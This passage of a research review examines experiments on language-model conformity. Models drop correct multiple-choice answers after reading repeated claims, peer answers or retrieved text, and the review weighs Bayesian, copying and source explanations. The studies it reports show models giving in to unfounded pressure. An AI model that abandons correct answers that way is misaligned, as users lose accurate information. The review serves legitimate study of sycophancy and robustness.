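| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 95.4% | −30.9 | +3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 63.8% | −9.9 | +2.7 |
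| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% | +9.2 | +29.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.0% | 48.5% | 63.0% | +6.5 | +21.0 |

Every model has a substantial floor, and experts exceed it in every model. Plain person labels raised the rate in Llama and Gemma but lowered it in the other four models. Half of the models are Qwens, which pull the average down. If each of the four families counted once, the increment for people would be about −4 points. The increments also depend on the question set. On a task about geometric shapes, the floor was only 47.0%, while people reached 62.8% and the expert panel reached 89.8%, 42.8 points above the floor.

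The increment is also a net figure, so opposite effects partly cancel out. Person labels could make a model give up some answers it would have kept against the bare text, and keep a larger number it would have given up. A small or negative increment therefore doesn't show that the speakers had no effect, and the sharp drop in Qwen2.5 7B when people made the claim suggests they had a large one.

### What the controls rule out

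Hu and Qu ran several more versions of the test to check whether a floor of this size came from a quirk of the original, such as the models reacting only to six identical lines or to a stray option letter.

They first reworded the six lines so that no two were identical. The floor was 65.9%, compared with 66.6% for identical lines, so on average it doesn't depend on word-for-word repetition. But the smallest model's rate fell from about 62% to 37.7%. Every reworded line still named the same option, so this control did not remove the repeated letter.

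To test whether the effect depends on option letters, they hid the answer options from two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had them answer in their own words. The floor was 75.4%, higher than in the multiple-choice test, but the models were also much less stable without options, and the plain re-ask alone changed about 49% of correct answers. The floor was 26.5 points above the re-ask, compared with 56 points in the main test, so the effect remains without option letters but is roughly half as large. The source increment for experts almost disappeared, at 2.1 points.

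Another version asserted an option that doesn't exist, such as E on a question with options A to D. The harmful revision rate dropped to 15.2%, below the rate for neutral filler. Six lines in the form of an answer are therefore not enough to confuse the models, and Hu and Qu concluded that the text has to name a real option. However, the control rules out copying less well than it rules out general confusion, because their method compares only the probabilities of the real options' letters. If a model copied the E, the method would count its answer as whichever real option was most probable.

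Choosing the pushed answer at random from the wrong options, instead of using the model's most likely error, lowered the floor only to 60.7%, so the high rate doesn't depend on always pushing that error. Lucky guesses alone don't explain it either, because the floor was still between 52% and 70% among answers to which the model had first given a probability above 0.99.

The next controls replaced the speakers with documents. The wrong answer appeared in a retrieved reference, an unknown webpage or a corrupted log, with no conversation around it. The harmful revision rate was 80.4% for the reference, 74.8% for the webpage and 67.7% for the log. The retrieved reference was about as persuasive as a panel of professors, so a source doesn't have to be a person to raise the rate.

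The most informative control kept six identical assertions and changed only a short phrase describing their source. It tested the same two models as the test without options, on two question sets.

| Description of the source | Harmful revision rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 97.0% |
| A person | 91.5% |
| A database | 85.3% |
| An expert | 98.7% |
| A retrieved reference | 98.9% |
| An unrelated random string | 52.0% |

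Describing the text as an unrelated random string cut the rate by 45 points, although the same answer appeared the same number of times. If the models only copied repeated text, the description should have made little difference, so they evidently also use some information about what the text is. But the rate was still 52%, whereas simply asking these models again changed only 7.5% of answers on the same question sets. Copying may account for much of that remaining 52%.

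### Repeated lines and distinct speakers

Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines. One version of the prompt repeated a single unattributed line one to six times, and the other attributed each line to a different named speaker. They used the same two models and question sets as in the comparison of source descriptions.

| Harmful revision rate with | One line | Two lines | Three lines | Six lines |
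| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same unattributed line | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

At every length, the repeated line overturned more correct answers than the distinct speakers did. Even one unattributed line overturned more than six people who agreed, so a high score against a group doesn't necessarily reflect the number of people in it.

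These figures also count against repetition as the cause. If repetition drove the effect, more copies should have produced more revisions, but the rate fell by 17 points as the number of lines rose from one to six. Hu and Qu suggest that a single line reads as a concise hint, while many identical lines start to look like interference. The floor in these models seems to come from asserting an answer, not repeating it, so "repeated text" is a slightly misleading name for it. With speakers, by contrast, the revision rate did rise at first, from 51.3% for one speaker to 68.6% for three.

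The results from a version with three lines for the wrong answer and three for the right one are just as hard to explain by simply counting lines. The average floor fell from 66.5% to 44.3%, as expected, but Gemma 2's rose from 42.0% to 57.9%, even though the prompt now contained half as many wrong lines and three correct ones. The order of the lines may have contributed.

The absolute levels deserve little weight. With the same models and question sets, six bare assertions gave 97.0% in the comparison of source descriptions and 74.7% here. Hu and Qu warn against comparing levels between these experiments. Still, the 22-point gap between two prompts without a speaker is larger than the increase they found for experts, so small differences in layout can matter more than the source.

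Repetition has a clearer effect when a prompt contains competing claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the facts were invented, the model had no knowledge of its own to fall back on. With one table each, the models tended to favour a government agency over a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the models' probabilities moved:

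- Two different users each posted the same table, so the prompt contained it twice. The average shift was 33.9 points.
- One user's table appeared twice. The shift was 30.0 points.
- Two users' names stood above a single copy of the table. The shift was 6.2 points.

The number of copies mattered far more here than the number of people behind them. Printing the same user's table again had almost as much effect as adding a second user with their own table, even though it added no information. Naming a second user without another copy had very little effect. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither side had a source. An instruction to consider the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the bias but usually didn't remove it.

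The two experiments are compatible. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a single assertion overturned over 90% of the two models' answers, so further copies could change few more. When two claims of equal length compete, an extra copy of one can lead a model to favor it.

### Summarising the peers' answers

Zhu and colleagues had already suspected that the repeated letters influenced the model's answers. They mapped *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text when it produces its next token. They did this for the chat version of Llama 3 on one MMLU question about neural networks, using a prompt in which every earlier participant chose B. The model also chose B, and its attention was concentrated on the repeated letters, with much less on the number of participants.

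This evidence is suggestive but weak. It comes from a single question, and heavy attention to a word doesn't show that the word caused the answer. A model that was counting votes would also have to attend to the letters.

Their remedy, *Question Distillation*, tests the idea more directly. It replaces the participants' separate lines with one sentence from the experiment's organiser, stating that all earlier participants chose B. The prompt still states that the group was unanimous, but the letter appears once instead of up to nine times. With this change, conformity on MMLU fell substantially, and the model got the neural network question right. If models conformed because a whole group disagreed with them, the summary should have produced nearly as much conformity as the full list. The result resembles the small shift that Schuster and colleagues found when two names shared one table.

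But the summary changes more than the number of copies. It gives the model the organiser's report of what the participants said instead of their own words. It also removes the run of participants answering in the same way, a pattern that a text predictor might simply continue. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a summary with extra copies of the letter, or a list of participants without the repetition, so their result can't separate these explanations.

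Lower conformity is also not always an improvement. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* retested Question Distillation and several other remedies on 23 models. Methods that made models keep more correct answers against wrong peers, including Question Distillation, also made them accept fewer corrections from right ones. A shorter list seems to weaken the peers' influence whether or not they are right. The same study found that going from one wrong peer to four raised conformity on MMLU from 11.2% to 22.8%. So adding peers does increase conformity in larger models when the peers are named, although each added peer again brought another copy of the answer.

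### Small models and larger ones

Hu and Qu tested models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same no-source comparison for frontier models. Hu and Qu argue that size alone doesn't remove the floor, since it rose from 62.1% in the smallest Qwen model to 91.8% in the largest. They chose open-weight models because their method needs the probability of each option, and they propose adapting it to commercial systems next.

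The Qwen trend comes from only three models in one family, and other work gives reason to doubt that the floor would be similar elsewhere. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed models a statement in five successive social media feeds, then asked them to rate how true it was on a seven-point scale. Qwen2.5 7B rated these statements 1.01 points higher than ones it had not seen, and a small Gemma 3 model rated them 0.98 points higher. The increase was only 0.10 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-5-nano's ratings did not change. Qwen2.5 7B, which has by far the highest floor in Hu and Qu's study, is therefore also unusually sensitive to text it has seen before.

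Frontier models seem to be much more selective about which repeated answers they follow than Hu and Qu's small models, which followed a randomly chosen wrong option nearly as often as their most likely error. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked six frontier models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 models, to choose a word to fill a gap in a sentence. The prompt then listed up to ten participants who all chose a less preferred word. With ten participants, the share of trials in which the model chose that word rose by 49 percentage points if the model sometimes wrote it unprompted, 30 points if it was a new word close in meaning to the model's preferred word, and zero if it was far from the preferred word in meaning. The prompt repeated the word ten times in every case, so repetition alone can't move these models to an implausible answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not test repeating the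 word without attributing it to anyone, so it is unknown how much of the 49-point rise depends on the participants.

### Whether an unattributed claim has a source

A model may still attribute the repeated lines to someone when the prompt names no speaker. A reader who finds "The answer is C" beside an exam question may take it for an answer key or a hint from the examiner. The lines also arrive with the request to answer again, so the model could attribute them to the user. If it did, the no-source condition would replace six weak sources with one that might be more authoritative. That would explain why the label "Person 1" lowers the rate in several models, since it rules out the more authoritative sources.

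Hu and Qu reply that by "speaker-free" they mean, in practice, that the condition mentions no explicit person, group or status. They accept that the model may still treat the text as evidence, which is the effect they want to measure. They also argue that the model is not imagining a hidden speaker, because inanimate containers such as the corrupted log produce rates at least as high as the floor. This second argument is weaker, because references and webpages have authors too, and a log records something that a system or a person wrote. The rate fell sharply when the text was described as a random string, the only description that implied it had no meaning.

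They also asked models to explain their harmful revisions. With no source in the prompt, only 2.9% of the explanations cited other people or a consensus, while 95% discussed the content of the question. But when the prompt contained people, 86.3% still discussed only the content, so models would probably not mention an imagined speaker even if they had imagined one.

The source can still matter a lot when the floor is large. Hu and Qu's lines from people and from experts repeat the answer equally often and in the same position, yet their rates differ by 22 points. Most of the experts' advantage came from the sentence introducing the panel. On questions where the model was initially less than 90% sure, the word "Expert" alone added 1.9 points to the floor, and the introduction added another 8.8.

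Experiments on newer models control the text even more tightly. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models a wrong claim in a single sentence and changed only who made it. Sources that seemed credible moved the models far more often than the user's own belief did. Repetition within the prompt can't explain this difference, because there was none. But the experiments didn't include an unattributed version of the claim, so they don't show how often the text alone would have moved the models.

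In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on a matter of taste, such as which fruit to display in a room, after seeing peers who preferred the other option. Four of the six followed their peers more often when the prompt described the vote as public than when it described it as anonymous. The same peers said the same lines in both versions, so repeated text can't account for the increase.

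Hu and Qu do not dispute that sources matter, but they ask benchmarks to report the plain re-ask rate, the no-source floor, the rate with named sources and the increment separately. They also ask benchmarks to compare repeated lines with distinct speakers whenever group size varies. Each benchmark would have to measure its own floor, because Hu and Qu's figure of 66.5% cannot simply be subtracted from other scores. The 12 models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* conformed to seven unlabelled participants only 13.3% of the time. That study showed the peers in a fresh conversation, whereas Hu and Qu left the model's first answer in view and asked again. This choice can have a large effect. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), hiding a small Qwen model's earlier answer raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%.

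## The case that models use peers' answers as evidence

On the third reading of these tests, a target model that changes its answer is using its peers' answers as evidence. It combines them with its own estimate and changes its answer when the combined evidence favors theirs. Deutsch and Gerard call this informational influence. If this reading is right, models should revise more often when their peers are more reliable and less often when they are surer of their own answers. The revisions should also be about the right size, which is harder to check because most tests don't define one.

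### How much a peer's answer is worth

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B, C and D 0.1 each. Each peer is right 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three options, so it names any particular wrong option 13.3% of the time. One peer now says B. The chance of hearing this was 0.6 if B is correct and 0.133 if A is correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A are multiplied by

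0.6 / 0.133 = 4.5.

The odds of B against A rise from 1:7 to 4.5:7, so A is still more likely. A second peer who reached B independently multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, to 20.25:7, which makes B more likely.

| What the model has seen | Probability of A | Probability of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No peers | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| One peer for B | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Two independent peers for B | 0.24 | 0.69 |
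| Three independent peers for B | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Six copies of one peer's answer | 0.52 | 0.33 |

With *n* independent peers, each right with probability *r* on a question with *k* options, the multiplier is (*r*(*k* − 1)/(1 − *r*))ⁿ. A model that starts with probability 0.97 on A and 0.01 on each alternative should switch only when at least four such peers agree on another answer. Peers who are right only 25% of the time on four-option questions do no better than guessing, so no number of them should change the model's answer.

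A copied answer adds no evidence, so if five of six peers copied the first, the six count as one. Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence. Six independent peers who all chose B would multiply the odds in its favor by about 8,300. If there is a one-in-ten chance that five of the six copied the first, the multiplier falls to about 7.6, and B is only slightly ahead of the next most likely answer, with a probability of 0.46 against 0.42. The drop is so large because six independent peers of this quality would all name the correct answer less than 5% of the time, which makes their agreement a sign of copying.

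The same discount applies in an information cascade. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), people choose between two options, and each has a private clue that is right with probability *q*. A person's choice reveals their clue only while the probability *b* that earlier choices give to one option is between 1 − *q* and *q*. If clues are right 70% of the time, two matching choices bring *b* to 0.84, which is above *q*. Later choices then reveal no more clues, so six matching choices are worth only two clues.

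A standard conformity prompt doesn't state how accurate the peers are or whether they saw each other's answers, so a conformity rate of 20% could be too high or too low. To judge whether a model revised its answer by the right amount, the experimenter has to state the peers' accuracy and independence, measure the model's own probabilities, and calculate how much they should have changed.

### An adviser of stated accuracy

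Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) built a test with such a standard, using a single peer, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. The target model chooses between two latitudes for a city. It is then told that another language model has answered the same question, and how often that adviser is right, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser and decided whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. In half of the trials the model can see its own first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaces it.

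The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the two answer letters, which they rescaled so that confidence matched accuracy. They could then compare its final confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. For example, if a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 63%. With two options, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

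As this rule prescribes, the main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer more often when the opposing adviser was more accurate and less often when its initial confidence was higher. But it switched far too easily. When its first answer was hidden, it switched in 85.0% of the trials with opposing advice. The table shows the confidence it needed to keep its answer against the adviser at least half the time.

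| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence above which an ideal observer keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept its answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The advice in the top row had an effect even though the prompt described the adviser as no better than chance. This could be because models lean towards whichever letter the prompt names, as in the no-source experiments.

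That explanation is incomplete because Gemma overreacted much more to opposing advice than to supporting advice. Opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, and supporting advice only 1.10 times as much. Part of this gap arises because confidence has less room to rise than to fall. If a model with 0.8 confidence gave twice the proper weight to an adviser who is right 70% of the time, it would overshoot by a factor of about 2.2 when opposed and 1.5 when supported. Too much faith in the adviser, or a general tendency to favour the letter it named, should therefore have made supporting advice more influential than it was, so Gemma seems to have been especially sensitive to contradiction.

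When Gemma could see its first answer, it changed that answer under opposing advice only 39.2% of the time. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21 even when the adviser gave no answer, so the model was treating its own earlier output as new evidence. After Kumaran and colleagues accounted for this boost, they found that the model still gave opposing advice twice the weight it should have. The two errors partly cancelled, leaving the model's confidence 0.09 above the ideal, compared with 0.30 below it when the first answer was hidden. A test that keeps the first answer visible can therefore produce a near-ideal result even when the model makes two opposite errors.

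GPT-4o also favoured its own answer when that answer was visible, and it gave opposing advice too much weight. These results support a limited version of the view that models use peers' answers as evidence, in which models respond to reliability but weigh it badly.

### A private clue against the advisers

Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, tried to separate informational from normative influence by adapting the cascade experiment from economics for nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each trial, the model had to choose between two equally likely options. It received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, described as humans or AI systems. It then reasoned step by step and gave its choice and a confidence from 50 to 100.

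The experiment gave the model three tasks, and within each one the clue and every adviser were equally accurate. They were right 70% of the time in the investment task (sorting start-ups into venture capital or conservative investments), 66.7% in the medical task (choosing between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis), and only 55% in the legal task (choosing between acquittal and conviction).

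Because all the signals are equally reliable, an ideal observer counts them. In the legal task, a lead of one signal makes an option 55% likely, a lead of two 60%, and a lead of three 65%. The models chose the more likely option in 85% to 100% of trials, depending on the task and the size of the lead, and reported more confidence when the lead was larger. Their average confidence for the three leads in the legal task was 56.7%, 61.4% and 68.2%, close to the ideal. This is good evidence that models can use others' choices as information when a prompt states how reliable those choices are.

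Zhong and colleagues looked for normative influence in trials where the private clue and the advisers' decisions cancelled out, making both options equally likely. They reasoned that a model under social pressure would side with the advisers. They also estimated the weight the models gave each source across all trials, on a scale where 1 is ideal. The last column of the table shows how accurate an ideal observer would have to assume the advisers were to give them the same weight as the models did.

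| Task | Stated accuracy | Sided with the private clue in tied trials | Weight on the clue | Weight on advisers | Adviser accuracy implied by the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 70% | 61% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 54% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Legal | 55% | 40% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |

In the legal task, the models sided with the advisers in most tied trials and gave the advisers almost twice as much weight as the clue. Zhong and colleagues concluded that high uncertainty adds a "normative-like" influence to the informational influence, much as people rely more on the group when they are unsure.

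This inference is weak. In a tied trial neither choice is a mistake, so a preference for the advisers' side doesn't reveal a motive. The weight of 1.55 also reflects only a small error, since the models treated advisers who were right 55% of the time as if they were right about 58% of the time. The ideal weight is measured in log odds, which are close to zero for a 55% signal, so a small misjudgment of accuracy changes the weight by a large factor. Rounding alone could produce this weight, because a model that reports 60% confidence where 55% is correct has doubled the log odds.

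Rounding doesn't explain why the advisers outweighed the clue, but treating their advice as evidence could. A real legal expert who recommends acquittal has usually considered more than one feature of the case, so a model may give the expert's view more weight than a single clue, even when the view is worth no more in the experiment. The experiment also can't show that uncertainty caused the shift, because each level of uncertainty had its own setting. The researchers would have to vary the accuracy within one setting to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the setting.

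Most importantly, the experiment did not vary whether anyone would approve or disapprove of the model's choice. Deutsch and Gerard did vary this, using partitions and a group prize, to separate the two kinds of influence. The closest comparison here is between human and AI advisers, whom the models weighted almost identically in all three settings. Overweighting a group's opinion can be an error in using evidence, and a different experiment would be needed to show that it is anything more.

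### Whether wrong peers have more influence than right ones

If models weigh evidence sensibly, peers should correct mistakes at least as easily as they cause them, because a model's own knowledge should count against wrong peers more often than against right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using four small open-weight models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. The target model answered alone, then read short statements from six named peers, such as "I would go with (B)", and answered again with its first answer still in view.

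The experiment had three groups of peers. In the first, a mixed group, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the second, all the peers gave the correct answer, and in the third, they all gave the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Compared with the mixed group, unanimous wrong peers raised the harmful revision rate by 47.3 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers raised the beneficial revision rate by only 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues concluded that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

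The baseline exaggerates this difference because it already favours the right answer. On a four-option question, three peers in the mixed group give the right answer and one gives each wrong answer, so the right answer leads each wrong one by two. If all six peers give the right answer, its lead grows to six, a change of four. If all six give the same wrong answer, the right answer trails it by six, a change of eight. Even a model that treated every peer alike would therefore face twice as large a push towards the wrong answer as towards the right one.

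| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

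Qwen followed unanimous peers nearly every time, whether they were right or wrong. It seems more than twice as easy to mislead as to correct when mixed peers are the baseline, but only because mixed peers had already corrected over half of its mistakes. Unanimous peers therefore raised the rate of correction by 43 points, compared with 91 points for the rate of being misled.

A fairer comparison is between the two unanimous groups, where the gap shrinks to 62.9% against 51.5%. This gap appears in three of the four models. Gemma's results are odd because it changed 30.6% of all its answers when the peers were unanimously correct, but only 5.0% of its wrong answers became right. At least five in six of its changes must therefore have been to answers that no peer gave. Those changes can't be explained by Gemma simply ignoring its peers or weighing what they said.

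Qu and colleagues warn that the two rates are measured on different questions. Harmful revisions can only happen on questions the model first answered correctly, and beneficial ones on questions it got wrong, which are probably harder. They suggest that an answer letter without an explanation may be enough to lower a model's confidence in its answer, but not enough to help it solve a hard problem. Difficulty could also make beneficial revisions more likely, because a model is usually less confident in its wrong answers and should therefore be easier to sway.

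Another of their results avoids most of this difficulty problem because it covers only questions the model first got wrong. On those questions, the model switched to the peers' agreed answer 56.8% of the time when that answer was also wrong, and about 53% of the time when it was right. These figures pool prompts with and without an authority label on one peer. The true gap must be larger, because some of the randomly drawn wrong answers were the ones the model had already given, so it couldn't switch to them. The models were therefore no better at accepting correct answers than wrong ones, even on the same hard questions.

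The asymmetry may still depend on the prompt. In Hu and Qu's experiment, which used similar models and questions, six people overturned the models' right answers and corrected their wrong ones at almost the same rate. The models' own knowledge did not give correct peers a clear advantage in either experiment, which is a larger problem for the view that models use peers' answers as evidence.

The models also changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure and gave no answer. Their reported confidence fell by almost three points on a ten-point scale. The loss of confidence is reasonable, since six unsure peers suggest a hard question, but the peers' doubts give no reason to prefer a different option.

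Qu and colleagues also gave some peers titles such as "team leader" or "research director". As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models became about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to those peers' answer when it was right, and about 28 points when it was wrong. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the titles, because the untitled peers always backed the opposite side, so five titled peers also formed a majority of five to one. When only one of six mixed peers had a title, the harmful revision rate rose from 15.6% to 20.6%.

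### Reasoning and reflection prompts

If thinking before answering helps a model weigh its peers' answers, its harmful revisions should fall while its beneficial ones stay the same or rise. Qu and colleagues tried two common methods. In one, the model reasoned step by step before both answers. In the other, it answered as usual and then received an instruction to reflect on the whole conversation and revise if necessary.

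| Prompt | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, all correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection afterwards | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Both methods made the models resist their peers whether or not the peers were right. With step-by-step reasoning, the share of wrong answers that models kept against six correct peers rose from 27.4% to 50.3%. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its own written argument, which is still in the conversation when it answers again. Some of this rise may be a selection effect, because reasoning also changed the first answers, and the mistakes that survive it are likely to be harder to correct. The reflection results don't have this problem, because the first two answers came from the standard prompts.

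Reflection led models to undo 41.1% of the harmful revisions that unanimous wrong peers had caused, but only 27.7% of the beneficial ones that unanimous correct peers had caused. This is better than reverting at random, but filtering out bad advice this way also discards many good revisions.

### Peers with a record of agreement

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a benchmark that, like BenchForm, gives the peers a history. It simulates a quiz in which the target model has played earlier rounds with the same peers. Its 3,000 questions cover reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity. The researchers build a separate version for each target model because the peers' answers depend on that model's own answers.

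They first record the model's answer alone and estimate its confidence from how much its predictions vary over repeated runs. They then write a history of four earlier rounds, which shows the model's answers and those of three to six peers. A *trust level* of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% sets how often the peers agreed with the model in those rounds. For the current question, they assign each peer one of three behaviours at random:

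- *Support*: the peer repeats the model's answer, right or wrong.
- *Oppose-hard*: the peer gives the wrong answer that the model finds most plausible, apart from its own.
- *Oppose-easy*: the peer gives the least plausible wrong answer if the model was right, and the correct answer if the model was wrong.

KAIROS reports four scores. *Accuracy* is the share of correct answers, and *robustness* is the change in accuracy when peers are present, relative to accuracy when the model answers alone. *Utility* is the beneficial revision rate. *Resistance* is one minus the harmful revision rate.

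A longer record of agreement made peers more persuasive. For Qwen2.5 14B, resistance to hard opposition fell from 67.5% at zero trust to 54.0% at full trust, and utility under easy opposition rose from 67.1% to 72.5%. Both changes are in the direction that would be expected if the model treated the record as evidence. But the peers' current answers mattered much more than their record. Peers who had disagreed with the model in every earlier round still overturned about a third of its correct answers.

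In KAIROS, "trust" means a peer's agreement with the model, which is only an indirect sign of the peer's accuracy. A model that is usually right has some reason to rely on peers who agree with it, but peers who share its mistakes will agree with it too. The published version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, uses the better word "rapport".

The benchmark also doesn't reward good use of the peers' records. The researchers set the trust level and the current behaviour independently, so a peer with a perfect history is no more likely to be right this time. The peers are also poor advisers overall. If the model was right, only the supporting peers are right, and if it was wrong, only the easy opponents are. On questions with more than two options, each peer is right a third of the time. A model that is right more often than that does best to ignore them, but the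 prompt doesn't include this information.

This affects how one should read the headline result, that peers usually lower accuracy. If *p* is the model's accuracy alone, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × utility − *p* × (1 − resistance).

A model that is right 70% of the time has about 2.3 times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct, so its utility would have to be 2.3 times its harmful revision rate to break even. Song and colleagues found that models lost more than they gained, and untrained versions of their five models lost 7.7% of their accuracy on average. Yet Qwen2.5 14B accepted corrections more readily than errors. At zero trust, it corrected 67.1% of its mistakes when peers gave the right answer, and abandoned 32.5% of its right answers under hard opposition. This pattern is the opposite of the one Qu and colleagues found, and is closer to what a model that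 weighed evidence would do.

Training changed how the models used their peers' answers. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples with the correct answer, Llama 3.2 3B corrected 94.5% of its mistakes under easy opposition, up from 44.1%. Qwen2.5 7B kept 100% of its right answers when peers supported them, up from 81.0%. A model that copied its peers would produce both results but do badly whenever the peers were wrong. The fine-tuned models did lose more accuracy with peers than the untrained ones, 15.8% on average. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer worked better when the training prompts included peers. Models trained this way averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers.

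The two versions of the study reach different conclusions about model size. The 2025 version tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged across trained and untrained models, the largest lost 12.2% of their accuracy and the smallest lost 6.3%. The published version concludes that larger models are more resilient and benefit more from prompts that encourage independence. The earlier result may partly reflect the arithmetic above, since a more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer mistakes for its peers to correct.

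## Which questions to ask: factual, opinion and in between

Most of the tests described so far use factual questions. Because these have an answer key, an experimenter can report separately how often peers made the target model's answer better or worse. Opinion questions have no answer key, so the experimenter can report a flip rate and whether the model moved towards its peers, but not how much harm the peers did. For example, a model that supports a tax when asked alone, then opposes it after seeing six peers oppose it, has changed its answer but hasn't made a mistake.

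Opinion questions have a different advantage. Following a peer's answer to a factual question may be reasonable, because the answer is evidence. Other people's preferences are weaker evidence about what one should prefer, so a model that follows them on a matter of taste looks more like a person trying to fit in. Opinion questions don't fully separate fitting in from using evidence, though. Bito and colleagues asked models which fruit to display in a room, sometimes telling them that their peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, and sometimes that they had not. Peers who have seen the room know something relevant even to a question of taste. A model might also treat an opinion poll as a request to predict the usual response, in which case its peers' answers are evidence of what that response is.

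Zhu and colleagues used both objective questions, whose answers can be verified, and subjective questions, whose answers depend on personal opinion or interpretation. They filtered for correct answers only in the objective sets, where a wrong answer could be either a false belief or an invention. They kept every subjective question because none has a right answer.

The two scores aren't comparable. Suppose a model answers 70% of a factual set correctly, and peers overturn 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The filtered score, which counts only the right answers, is 10%, but the score over the whole set would be 19%. If the model were exactly as easy to sway on an opinion set, it would appear almost twice as prone to conformity there, because the opinion score would still include the answers that are easier to overturn.

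Zhu and colleagues also found that adding a dissenter lowered models' conformity about as much on opinion questions as on factual ones. A 1969 study of people by Vernon Allen and John Levine found that a dissenter lowered conformity less on opinion questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models treat the two kinds of question alike because they learn opinions from text in the same way as facts.

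### Flip rates on six question sets

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, applied the same rule to factual and opinion questions and kept all of them. The main target model, GPT-4o mini, answered each question alone and then again after reading that one other agent thought the answer was, say, C. The researchers used the target model's own probabilities to choose the peer's answer, which could be the model's first choice, its second choice, a random choice or its least likely option.

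Three of their question sets are factual: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). They classed the other three as opinion: OpinionQA (from American polls), GlobalOpinionQA (from surveys in many countries) and Social IQA (about everyday social situations).

| Question set | Class in Cho and colleagues | Accuracy alone | Flip rate, peer gives second choice | Flip rate, peer gives least likely option |
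| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | Factual | 45% | 51% | 25% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Factual | 35% | 58% | 37% |
| ARC-Challenge | Factual | 93% | 9% | 4% |
| OpinionQA | Opinion | No key | 61% | 52% |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Opinion | No key | 69% | 56% |
| Social IQA | Opinion | Not reported | 16% | 9% |

When the peer repeated the model's own first choice, the flip rate was between 1% and 5%, so little of this is noise. With the second choice, the factual sets average 39% and the opinion sets 49%, but within each class the rates differ by about 50 points. The class of a question therefore predicts much less than which set it comes from. (The overall average in the study, 48%, weights every question equally, so it is mostly a result about MMLU-Pro, which supplies 62% of the questions.)

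Differences in the model's confidence could also explain why some question sets produce more flips than others. Across the three factual sets, the lower the model's accuracy, the more often it flipped. Across all six sets, Cho and colleagues found the most flips where the model had given its own first answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. An opinion poll might produce many flips only because the model has no strong preference among the options.

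The low rate at which the model moves on Social IQA seems to support this only if the questions are treated as matters of opinion, and they have an answer key. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) collected correct and incorrect answers for each question in *Social IQA*. One asks why Jordan leaned towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the correct answer is that he didn't want anyone else to hear. Cho and colleagues used 1,954 questions, the same number that *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) gives for the development set, so they could have scored the answers.

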